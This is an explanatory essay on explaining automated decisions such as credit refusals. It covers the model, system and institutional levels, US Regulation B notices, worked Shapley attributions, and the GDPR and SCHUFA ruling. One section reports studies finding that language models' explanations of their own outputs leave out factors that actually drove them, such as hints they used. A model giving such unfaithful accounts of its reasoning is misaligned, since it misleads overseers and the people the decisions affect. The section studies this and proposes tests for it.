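# Explaining automated decisions: the model, the system and the institution

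## What can be explained: the model, the system and the institution

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to produce scores and recommendations that staff act on. Banks use it to grant or refuse credit, employers to screen applicants, and public bodies to calculate benefits. Explaining such a decision means giving someone, often the person it affects, enough information to understand how and why it was made. European data protection law requires such explanations for some automated decisions. The branch of computer science that studies them is called explainable artificial intelligence. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to a 2016 call for research by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

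Most of that research concerns the model, which is the formula, rule set or trained program that turns data about a person into a score, class or recommendation. The model is usually one part of a decision system, which also includes the input data, the thresholds, the surrounding software, the staff and the appeal steps. The institution is the company or public body that chose to use the system, set its purpose and is answerable for its results. No single statute sets out this three-level division, which is a way of sorting duties that laws and scholars describe in various terms.

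### One refused loan

Tajouri and colleagues use a credit example with numbers small enough to follow by hand. An applicant has a monthly income of 900 euros, a stable job and two recent defaults. A model trained on the records of past borrowers estimates the probability that the applicant will fail to repay, on a scale from 0 to 1. To explain the estimate, the bank can use feature attribution, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. The calculation starts from 0.4, the model's average output, then adds 0.2 for the low income and 0.3 for the defaults, and takes off 0.1 for the stable job:

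0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8

This is a model-level explanation, an account of how inputs produced the model's output. The applicant learns that the defaults weighed most.

The rest of the system determines whether an estimate of 0.8 leads to a refusal. Suppose the bank turns down anyone above 0.6, and its procedures send each refusal to a loan officer who can overrule it. Suppose too that nobody has opened the officer's queue for months, and that the software posts the refusal letter after ten days whether or not anyone has looked at the file. The system-level explanation covers the cut-off, the data, the queue and the timer, which together led to the refusal letter.

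The bank could also have bought another model, predicted something other than default, or set the cut-off at 0.85. An institutional explanation is an account of why the bank uses this system, on what authority, with what tests and safeguards, and who is responsible. In this case, the explanation might be that the credit committee adopted the model after testing it on two years of past loans, chose default as the target because defaults cause the bank's losses, and set the cut-off to keep those losses within a limit. It might also name the head of retail lending as responsible for the results.

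| Level | Question | Who holds the information | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | How did the inputs produce this score? | The developer, who may be an outside supplier | The applicant, to plan or to spot a wrong input; technical auditors |
| Decision system | How did the score become this decision? | Case handlers, IT staff, suppliers of data | The applicant and any adviser; a reviewer or court hearing a challenge |
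| Institution | Why decide this way, and who answers for it? | Managers and lawyers; minutes, contracts and impact assessments | Regulators, courts, legislators, the public |

A correct answer at one level can leave questions at the other levels unanswered. If the two defaults belong to another customer with the same name, the attribution is still right, because the model did add 0.3 for them. But if the model simply adds up its shares and treats more defaults as more risk, a clean record would contribute zero or less, and the estimate would drop to 0.5 or below. The applicant should have had the loan, but only someone who checks the bank's records against what the applicant actually borrowed and repaid will discover this.

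Now imagine that the records are accurate and 0.8 is a fair estimate. A second bank with the same model and a cut-off of 0.85 would lend, and the attribution gives no help in deciding which bank has drawn the line in the right place. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, put the structure in one line. Their model estimates the chance of repayment, so a high number is good news:

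approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise refuse

p̂ is the model, x̃ is the information the lender holds about the applicant (which may differ from the true facts, x), and τ is the threshold. Raising τ means rejecting more people who would have repaid, while lowering it means accepting more who will default. The lender chooses τ, and Freiesleben and colleagues call this choice an ethical decision. Even a complete explanation of p̂ does not cover the accuracy of x̃ or the choice of τ.

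Using the formula also assumes that repayment is the right thing to predict. Institutions often can't measure what they want to know, so they use a measurable substitute. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, cite the use of health costs as a stand-in for health needs. A model can predict costs very well, and an attribution can describe it faithfully, while patients who need care but have cost little so far lose out. The fault is in the choice of target, so the body that made the choice has to explain it.

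### Other ways of cutting the layers

*What goes into an explanation?*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), separates outcome-based explanations, which concern the result in a particular case, from process-based ones, which concern how an organisation governed the design and use of its system. It also lists six types of explanation that cut across this division: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. The list is useful as a checklist, and the responsibility type (who runs each stage, and whom to contact for a human review) covers matters that technical work on explanation tends to skip. But the two-way division is too coarse for the refused loan, because the unread queue and the committee's choice of target would both count as process, even though different people know about them and different bodies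 can correct them.

*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) uses four layers: the model, the decision support tools that staff see on their screens, the firm's enterprise architecture, and the wider sociotechnical system of laws, markets and affected people. The paper is about what competes with explainability inside a financial firm, so its architecture layer deals mainly with speed and cost. A refused applicant has little use for an account of the bank's computing budget. If the budget does matter, for example because it left the review queue without staff, it belongs in the explanation of the system or the institution. The bank cannot explain the laws and markets of the outermost layer on its own behalf, though it must explain itself to some of the bodies in that layer. Three levels, the model, the system and the institution, are enough to trace a decision back to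 the people who can answer for it.

### Answering to someone

A bank could publish all three accounts without being accountable to anyone. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress. For Bovens, the possibility of some consequences distinguishes accountability from the "non-committal provision of information".

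By this definition, a bank that describes its scoring model on its website is transparent, but the description does not make it accountable, because no particular person has to read the page and readers cannot demand a reply. If the same description goes to a banking supervisor who can summon the head of lending and order a change, it becomes part of an accountability relationship. A refused applicant alone is a weak forum, able to ask questions and pass judgement but with little power to impose consequences unless an appeal body or a court backs the complaint. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but the definition applies equally well to a private lender if some forum has power over it.

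The definition contains two verbs, explain and justify, which mean different things. For Tajouri and colleagues, an explanation is a factual account of the process that led to the decision, and it succeeds when the listener understands it. A justification gives reasons for accepting the decision. In their loan example, the bank explains that the applicant's income is below the threshold needed to cover the instalments safely. Even if that is true and clear, the applicant may still ask why the threshold is legitimate. To justify it, the bank would have to add that the threshold follows from a policy meant to protect borrowers from debts they cannot afford, that it rests on statistical models and regulatory guidelines, and that applicants close to it can have a second review or a different product. The justification succeeds if a reasonable person could accept these reasons, even if the applicant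 dislikes the outcome.

Their evidence that this gap matters comes from Parcoursup, the platform through which French school-leavers apply to university. Rejected applicants bring around 23,000 appeals a year to the regional education authorities, and heads of popular courses can receive 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons in a short period, which they tend to answer with standard letters. The ministry can explain its matching algorithm and point to the law behind it, but applicants believe that a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice, and neither the algorithm nor the law addresses that belief. The case study, which relies on existing surveys and published testimony, makes a good case that the current explanations fail to persuade applicants, but it does not test whether better reasons would.

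Justifications can also mislead, because the reasons a body gives may not be the reasons it had. Tajouri and colleagues imagine an employer that rejects everyone living outside a wealthy district and says it wants to support the local economy. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, similarly argues that a "mere justification" can establish that a decision was permissible without showing how the decision-maker reached it or whether it had the authority to decide. An institutional explanation therefore needs dates, names and test results as well as reasons, so that a forum can check whether the committee weighed those reasons when it chose the model or came up with them after the complaints came in.

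### The next decision and the last one

People who receive a refusal may want recourse, which is something they can change to get a different decision next time, or contestation, which is a challenge to the existing decision on the ground that it is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish the two by what the applicant believes. A loan applicant seeking recourse accepts that the bank judged correctly and wants to become a better risk, so that the bank lends and the loan gets repaid, while one contesting the refusal maintains that the original loan would have been repaid.

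The favoured tool for recourse is the counterfactual explanation, which states what changes to the inputs would have led to a different output. "With 100 euros more a month, you would have had the loan" is easy to grasp, and the bank can produce such statements without going into the model's internal workings. Contesting a decision calls for different counterfactuals. Huang and Grote point out that the most damning ones concern traits that a person cannot readily change and that the decision-maker should not have used, as in "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview". Advice on recourse is useful only if it concerns things a person can change, so a single sentence in a refusal letter will rarely serve both purposes.

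Supplying the counterfactuals that would expose discrimination also takes a lot of work. A model may favour white men even if it gives no advantage to white applicants as such or to men as such, so someone has to test combinations of traits. Three yes-or-no traits make seven combinations, and ten make 1,023. Many counterfactuals are also true of any one refusal, and the party whose decision is in question chooses which to send. Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" queries to the model.

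Huang and Grote require a challenger to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should make the lender reverse its decision, and explanations of the model do badly by that standard. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. This odd result suggests that the model goes wrong in some cases similar to this one, but it does not establish that this refusal was wrong. Stronger evidence would be an incorrect entry in the file, a relevant fact that the lender ignored, or a set of equally good models that give different results for this person. Together, the two papers suggest that a model-level explanation can sometimes trigger a review but will seldom be enough to reverse the decision. The evidence that justifies a reversal is more often in the file, at the level of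 the decision system.

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out challenges to the lender's norms. An applicant who thinks a cut-off of 0.6 is too strict for everyone is objecting to the policy, and needs the institution's reasons for it and a forum that can change it.

### Why anyone is owed an explanation

Explanations take time and money, so a right to them needs justification. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) bases it on people's interest in what it calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. This includes having a say over the rules, planning one's conduct by them, and getting mistakes and unfairness corrected. On this view, the interest in self-advocacy becomes weighty where an institution is hierarchical and people cannot realistically avoid it. Opacity threatens that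 interest, and people have a right to explanations if these protect it better than the alternatives do and the burden of providing them is tolerable.

It matters whether something easier to provide than an explanation would be enough. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for every one. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on the personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal employment regulator. The family needed little evidence to act, but Vredenburgh asks what would have happened if Behm's father had not been a lawyer. Most people cannot tell from a test score that anything is wrong, but an employer's stated reasons for relying on the test would give them something to dispute.

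Vredenburgh opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero goes through arrest, hearings and execution without learning the charge. The argument covers opaque bureaucracies as fully as opaque models, so it doesn't require a trace of the model's arithmetic. Vredenburgh asks instead that people be given the relevant rules in general terms and the reasons for them, along with free help from experts, such as caseworkers, in using them. Vredenburgh also concedes that an explanation of a benefit refusal cannot overturn it where no appeals process exists.

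Critics doubt that there is a right to an explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have reason to want are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. This objection is stronger against demands for the inner logic of a complex model than against requests for the bank's cut-off and the reasons for it, which the bank can state whatever kind of model it uses. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and also reject a right to explanations of whole systems. They argue that such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to secure what its defenders want, and that the cases in which only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision are too rare and scattered to support it. How rare these cases are is partly a question of fact. Audits can find many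 errors without explanations being given to the people affected. But if an audit puts wrongful refusals at two per cent, a refused applicant still cannot tell whether their own refusal was wrongful.

Lazar starts from the public rather than the person refused. Power over others, even when used well, is in tension with individual liberty, equality and a community's control over its own affairs. Those who govern must therefore have good aims, follow proper procedures and hold real authority, and the community that authorises them must be able to check that they do. Lazar imagines a town that appoints a hundred litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up some rubbish but cannot prove their appointment. The town has failed to give the constables authority, because nobody can verify that they have it.

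On this argument, the duty to explain is owed mainly to the political community, which includes the people subject to decisions, and it concerns systems more than single cases. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out which rules a system applies, what evidence it uses and who authorised whom to run it. The details of the model matter only to the extent that they bear on those points. A decision that is right for the person concerned can still wrong everyone else if the body that made it had no authority to do so. The institutional level should therefore be explained even when no one has complained.

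One reply is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would take a drug that works for unknown reasons over a weaker one that doctors understand. Lazar answers that medicine has controlled trials, and doctors whose interests match their patients'. Many automated decisions have neither. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, and a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

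The argument fits some institutions better than others. Lazar includes private companies among those who govern, and demands more of them as the stakes rise, but one lender among many has less power over people than a benefits office whose clients have nowhere else to go. Vredenburgh similarly allows that detailed personal explanations matter less where lenders use a variety of scoring models. Yet American law, as Vredenburgh notes, requires a lender to give the principal reasons for every adverse decision, while an employer has to justify a hiring practice only after a troubling statistical pattern emerges.

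## Credit refusals in the United States: reasons drawn from the model

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 now forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, sex, religion, age and income from public assistance. In 1976 Congress added a duty to tell applicants why they were refused. The duty applies to any "adverse action", which includes refusals and steps against existing customers, such as closing a credit line. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, administers the detailed rules, which are in Regulation B.

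The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), guidance for enforcement agencies, traces the purposes of the duty to state reasons to a 1976 Senate report and a 1983 court ruling. The duty makes it harder for lenders to discriminate unnoticed. It also helps applicants learn how to improve their credit standing and get lenders' mistakes corrected. The same short notice therefore has to support both recourse and contestation.

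The statement of reasons must be specific and give the principal reasons. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. It has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision, and can either include the reasons or explain how to ask for them. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". They must include every principal reason, even a factor with no obvious connection to repayment, such as the age of the applicant's car.

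Under the commentary, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The regulation does not set a number of reasons, but the bureau considers more than four unlikely to help.

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* supplies sample notices, so most lenders don't have to write their own. The first sample lists 23 reasons to tick, including "length of employment", "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "bankruptcy", followed by a blank space for any other. Lenders who use the forms properly satisfy the regulation, but they must not tick a reason merely because it is the closest one listed. A lender that considers references from banks but not from finance companies must write "insufficient bank references" instead of the "insufficient credit references" found on some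 standard forms.

### Two circulars and their withdrawal

In May 2022, the CFPB issued its first circular on complex models, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It announced at the time that lenders owe applicants specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). The bureau later said that this duty holds even when a lender doesn't understand its own technology well enough to comply, so a lender could not defend an empty notice by citing the complexity of its chosen model.

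The bureau's 2023 circular addressed vague reasons. Some models use data from outside the application and the credit file that people would not expect to matter for a loan. If a model refuses an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably still break the rule, even if the lender regards profession as a sign of future earnings, because it does not name the factor that the model used. The CFPB also considered a lender that cuts a customer's credit line because of where the customer shops. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to name something like the type of shop or the goods. A similar case arose in 2008, when the Federal Trade Commission accused a card company, CompuCredit, of limiting credit lines partly because customers had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

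The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a Federal Register notice (2025). It said that it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back enforcement and so needed less guidance, and that nobody's reliance on the old documents justified keeping them. The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but as of December 2026 it has reissued neither circular, and both remain listed in the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*.

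Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and the regulation. The circulars were general policy statements that created no legal requirements, and the bureau took their main points from the regulation, the commentary and the notes to the sample forms, which all remain in place. A lender that ticks the closest available reason is still breaking the rules. The withdrawal removed the bureau's published opinion on harder cases, such as the profession and the shops, and some of the pressure to comply. In the withdrawal notice, the bureau said that it would reduce its enforcement to what statutes require, and noted that state attorneys general, the banking agencies and the Federal Trade Commission have overlapping powers.

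One of those banking agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks and has since issued a framework for their use of AI. Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework does not address the risk of models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group also says the OCC left out the basic supervisory principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks. The news report gives no reply from the agency. Even if these criticisms are right, national banks still have to send the notices that Regulation B requires.

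### From a score to a list of reasons

A credit model may combine a large number of inputs, and the lender has to pick out a few of them. Feature attribution is one way to choose. A small invented scorecard is enough to follow the calculation:

score = 600 + 2 × years of credit history − utilisation (%) − 30 × missed payments

Utilisation is the percentage of available credit that a person is using. The lender approves anyone who scores 540 or more. An applicant with three years of history, 70% utilisation and one missed payment scores 600 + 6 − 70 − 30 = 506, so the lender refuses the application.

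To say how much each factor contributed to the refusal, the lender needs someone to compare the applicant with. This comparison point is the baseline. Take an average applicant, with ten years of history, 30% utilisation and half a missed payment, who scores 575. The refused applicant has seven years less history, which costs 2 × 7 = 14 points. Their utilisation is 40 points higher, which costs 40, and the extra half of a missed payment costs 15. The three shares account for the whole gap between the two scores:

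−14 − 40 − 15 = −69 = 506 − 575

If the notice lists the two largest shares, utilisation comes first and missed payments second. But the lender might instead compare applicants with the best possible profile, say 25 years of history, no utilisation and no missed payments, which scores 650. For the same applicant, model and score, the shares are then −44 for history, −70 for utilisation and −30 for the missed payment, so length of history replaces the missed payment as the second reason.

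Regulation B leaves the method to the lender, within limits. The CFPB describes two acceptable baselines in the commentary: the average of all applicants, and the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Any other method is acceptable if it gives substantially similar results, which the best-profile method might not. The two approved baselines can also disagree with each other. Suppose that people who just pass have, on average, eight years of history, 46% utilisation and one missed payment:

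| Baseline | History, utilisation, missed payments | Baseline score | Share of history | Share of utilisation | Share of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants | 10 years, 30%, 0.5 | 575 | −14 | −40 | −15 |
| Average of those who just pass | 8 years, 46%, 1 | 540 | −10 | −24 | 0 |
| Best profile | 25 years, 0%, 0 | 650 | −44 | −70 | −30 |

Compared with applicants who barely pass, this applicant loses no points for the missed payment, because those applicants also missed one. A lender can therefore change the second reason in its letters by switching between two methods that the bureau expressly accepts.

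The scorecard's total is easy to divide among the factors because the scorecard only adds and subtracts, so each factor changes the score by the same amount whatever the others are. Many models have interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose the lender takes off a further 20 points from anyone who has both a missed payment and utilisation above 50%, and we change the best profile to the refused applicant's values one at a time. If utilisation changes first, it lowers the score by 70 points, and the missed payment then lowers it by 50, including the extra penalty. If the missed payment changes first, it lowers the score by 30 points, and utilisation then lowers it by 90. Neither order is more correct than the other.

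Shapley values settle the matter by averaging over every possible order. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. In the example, utilisation gets the average of −70 and −90, which is −80, and the missed payment gets the average of −50 and −30, which is −40. History still gets −44. The shares add up to −164, exactly the gap between 650 and the applicant's new score of 486. In general, the Shapley value of factor i is

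φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of factors and S is any set of factors that excludes i. The term v(S) is the score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest stay at the baseline. The second bracket is the change in the score when factor i is added to S, and the fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. Three factors can be ordered in six ways and ten in 3,628,800, so software usually takes shortcuts or estimates the average. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, is a widely used family of such methods. Shapley values don't depend on the order of the factors, but they still depend on the choice of baseline, which is used to calculate v(S).

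### Fixing the stated reason

Suppose the lender uses the average of all applicants and lists utilisation and the missed payment as its reasons. The applicant gets the missed payment cleared from the record and applies again. The score rises to 536, but the lender refuses again.

The notice was true, but an attribution measures how far the applicant falls short of the baseline, while the decision depends on how far they fall short of the cut-off. This applicant needs 34 more points, and clearing the missed payment would add only 30. Paying down debt until utilisation falls from 70% to 36% would be enough. Clearing the missed payment and reducing utilisation to 66% would also be enough and is far easier, but the applicant could not learn this from a list of factors or their shares. "Length of credit history" would also be a true reason, but the applicant would have to wait 17 years for a longer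 history to make up the shortfall.

Cheon and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, found this fault in the way lenders draw reasons from attribution methods. The lists can include features that would not lead to approval however the applicant changed them, and lenders can send them to people for whom no available change would work. The paper proposes choosing each feature by the chance that changing it would alter the decision. On the scorecard, that chance would be zero for the missed payment, so it would drop off the list.

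A counterfactual explanation would also avoid the problem, but it is not always better than a list of reasons. Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) found that for refusals with a single reason, reason codes, the short phrases used in notices, did as well as counterfactuals. A person with only one thing to correct may only need to be told what it is.

A refusal is harder to explain usefully when it has several independent reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing. Federal rules bar a family from admission if its net assets are above $100,000 or if it owns a home it could live in, and this family fails both tests. Gemma-4-12B, a small language model given the rules and the application, explained that the assets were above the limit and cited the correct regulation. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the housing authority will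 refuse again because of the home.

Whether an explanation offers a way out in such cases is a matter of logic. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a refusal, and let C be the changeable facts that the explanation cites. Changing facts in C can reverse the decision only if

C ∩ Rⱼ ≠ ∅ for every j

The explanation must cite at least one fact from every independent reason. The housing explanation cites the assets, which covers the first reason but not the second. Citing one reason is enough only when it shares a fact with all the others.

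Arunkumar tested how often language models meet this condition. Arunkumar converted seven sets of rules into programs, three for American benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid) and four for software that controls access to computer systems. The programs were small enough that Arunkumar could check every possible combination of facts and calculate exactly whether changing what an explanation cited could lead to approval. The test used 420 refusals from these programs, half with a single reason and half with several. Twenty models, which had not made the decisions, wrote 141,750 explanations under various instructions. In the standard setup, each model received the request, the refusal and the rules, and had to write two to four sentences for an audit log.

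In six of the seven systems, when a refusal had several reasons, citing one correct reason almost never told the applicant enough to reverse it. On refusals with several reasons, the five commercial models cited enough of them for a reversal in 92% to 99% of cases. Open models of 27 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did so in 44% to 97% of cases, and those of 8 to 21 billion in 23% to 70%. Letting four of the open models reason before answering raised their rates to between 89% and 99%. All groups did worse as the number of reasons grew, and with four or more the commercial models averaged 84%.

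Checking whether the stated reasons were correct did not reveal the failures. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% would still have left the person refused after acting on them. Arunkumar also asked three language models to judge explanations. They gave 84% to 89% of them one of the top two marks when asked whether the reasons were true, but these marks did little to identify the useful ones. The best judge separated useful from useless explanations almost perfectly when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. A lender that audits its notices only for accuracy could miss the same fault.

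Adding one sentence to the instructions that asked for every rule behind the refusal raised the success rate of the 14 open models with the most room to improve by 14 to 61 percentage points. Telling a model to say what the applicant should change made almost no difference. Without the text of the rules, the best open model's success rate fell from 97% to 58%, and on public housing from 100% to 15%. A bank that buys its scores from a supplier and has a language model write the letters could be in a similar position, having to explain a decision without access to what produced it.

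These success rates are generous because they count an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it cites would lead to approval, even if it does not mention that change. Three of the smaller models were told to propose changes, and when Arunkumar carried these out, only 17% to 21% of the models' explanations led to approval. Many refusals had no remedy because they rested on facts that a person cannot reasonably change, such as citizenship. None of these percentages describes real applicants, since the combinations of facts were artificial, and no human readers took part.

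On a credit scorecard, unlike in public housing, strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another, so a single large change may be enough for approval. But lenders also refuse applicants automatically for reasons such as bankruptcy or a bad history with the same lender, and these bars work like the housing rules. If an applicant faces five of them, the fifth matters as much as the first, so the bureau's doubt about giving more than four reasons seems misplaced in such cases. Arunkumar recommends naming every reason, or at least saying that there is more than one.

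### Language models explaining themselves

The rules in Arunkumar's tests were outside the language model, so there was a correct answer to check the explanation against. If a lender instead had a language model assess the application and then asked it why it recommended refusal, someone would have to find out whether the stated reasons were the ones that produced the recommendation.

Recent research gives reason to doubt language models' explanations of their own outputs. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions and found that models that used a hint often left it out of their written reasoning. Arunkumar cites Matton and colleagues (2025) and Nguyen and colleagues (2026), among others, as evidence that models' explanations often omit influential factors or do not account for the output. On counterfactuals,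 Arunkumar cites Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), among others, for the finding that the changes a model says would alter its answer often fail to do so or are much larger than necessary. Kalyvas and colleagues (2026) found fewer such errors in larger models.

A lender therefore cannot treat a fluent paragraph from the model as proof of which factors the model used, although the reasons given for a particular credit recommendation may be true. Regulation B requires the lender to report those factors accurately. A better test is to change the cited factor, run the application again and see whether the recommendation changes. Pawar and colleagues (2026) test language models in this way. Even if the recommendation changes, another, unmentioned factor may have mattered more.

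### Explanations produced after the fact

The doubt extends to opaque models of every kind. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, object to the usual practice of letting a complex model decide and then using a second algorithm to explain the result. They argue that these after-the-fact explanations are a poor guide to what a person should do next, because several different explanations can fit the same decision. The reasons given may also not be the real ones, because the second algorithm did not make the decision. They call these methods "insincere-by-design" and conclude that they cannot support blame or praise, which depend on knowing why a decision-maker acted.

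Some explanation methods build a simple imitation of the complex model and describe the imitation. If the two differ for a particular applicant, an American lender's notice may name a factor that played little part in the refusal. The lender would then have broken the legal requirement to give accurate reasons without knowing it.

One reply is that regulators can require simple models. Babic and Cohen distinguish explainable models from interpretable ones, such as linear regressions and shallow decision trees, whose workings people can read directly. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that designers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. Babic and Cohen think this may reduce accuracy in some fields, but that it is better to acknowledge the trade-off than to pretend that after-the-fact explanations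 avoid it. A lender using a less accurate model would refuse more people who would have repaid, or approve more who will default. The loss of accuracy depends on the lender's data, so a general ban on complex models would need evidence from credit.

The invented scorecard is about as simple as a model can be, yet its second reason still changed with the baseline. Simplicity guarantees that the shares come from the model that made the decision, but not that there is only one possible list of reasons. The list would matter less if the lender also disclosed the formula and the cut-off, because applicants could then work out what would get them to 540.

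A recent proof might seem to put full explanations out of reach. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that an AI system that performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful to its behaviour. Leaving aside small terms, their inequality is

expected log-perplexity + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ expected complexity of the right output, given the input

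Perplexity measures how badly a system predicts, and the complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. If the right-hand side is large, either the predictions are poor or the explanation is too long for anyone to understand. Suzuki and Wang have in mind systems that write text or generate images. For a credit model whose only outputs are "will repay" and "will default", the right-hand side is tiny, because a very short program can print either. The inequality therefore does not rule out a short and faithful account of such a model. An adverse action notice also has to give only the main factors in one decision, not describe the model's whole behaviour.

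### Outside the notice

A notice can comply fully with Regulation B and still cover little beyond the model, because it need not include the data on the applicant. Other rules fill part of this gap. If the lender used a credit report, the applicant can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute any errors in it. A Colorado law will go further from 1 January 2027, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show them all the data that AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. An applicant refused because of somebody else's missed payment could then find the error even if it came from outside the credit file.

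The notice does not have to state the cut-off either. In the scorecard example, the applicant would learn that utilisation and a missed payment counted against them, but not that they scored 506 and needed 540. If the lender raised the cut-off to 580, the applicant would fall short by 74 points instead of 34, and the lender would also refuse the average applicant, who scores 575. The reasons in the letter would still be the same if the lender used the average of all applicants as the baseline.

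Refusal letters contain at most one sentence about the model's target, the outcome it was built to predict. The CFPB's sample letter for lenders that use credit scoring states that the point values come from analyses of many customers' repayment histories, but not what the lender counted as a failure to repay. A lender that counts any payment 30 days late will get different point values from one that counts only loans it has written off, and the applicant has no way to tell which definition their lender used.

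Any human role is also hard to detect. When a lender combines a score with an officer's judgement, the official commentary requires the reasons to come from the stage at which the application failed. If the score is borderline and an officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. But the lender does not have to say which reasons came from the officer, or whether an officer was involved at all. The same reason, such as "length of employment", may be given whether an officer studied the file or no one opened it.

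## Credit scores in Austria and Germany: what the logic of a decision includes

American rules require a lender that refuses an application to give the reasons, no matter who calculated the score. German and Austrian lenders often get their scores from a credit bureau, a private company that collects data on people's contracts and debts and estimates how likely they are to pay. SCHUFA is the best-known German bureau. The opposition party Die Linke describes such ratings as a routine part of decisions about loans, tenancies and everyday contracts in a parliamentary question, which is reprinted in the federal government's reply, *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (Bundesregierung, 2026).

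Someone refused a loan because of a credit bureau's score has to deal with both the bank and the bureau. The bank knows its own cut-off but not how the bureau calculated the score, and the bureau leaves the decision to the bank. In a lecture, Blasek (2025) described the resulting loop in Germany, where the bank could not explain the score and the bureau offered only general information because, in its view, it had not decided anything. The applicant was eventually referred to the supervisory authority.

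### Two articles of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to find out whether anyone is making such decisions about them, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences.

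The regulation mentions an explanation of a decision only in its preamble, in recital 71. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that people therefore had no right to an explanation of a particular decision, only to general information about how a system works. Selbst and Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, which amounts to a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court later took a similarly broad view, that people should learn both the weight factors carry in general and the reasons for their own result.

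### When a score counts as the decision

The adviser's opinion came in a case about SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from the bureau. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and said its customers made the decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled (case C-634/21) that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court reasoned that applicants could otherwise demand an explanation only from the lender, which generally does not have the information.

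Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the bank uses it. A score of 506 determines the outcome if the bank refuses everyone below 540, but it may not if an officer treats it as one document among many. The bureau calculates the score the same way in both cases, so an applicant who wants an explanation from the bureau needs to know how the bank uses the score.

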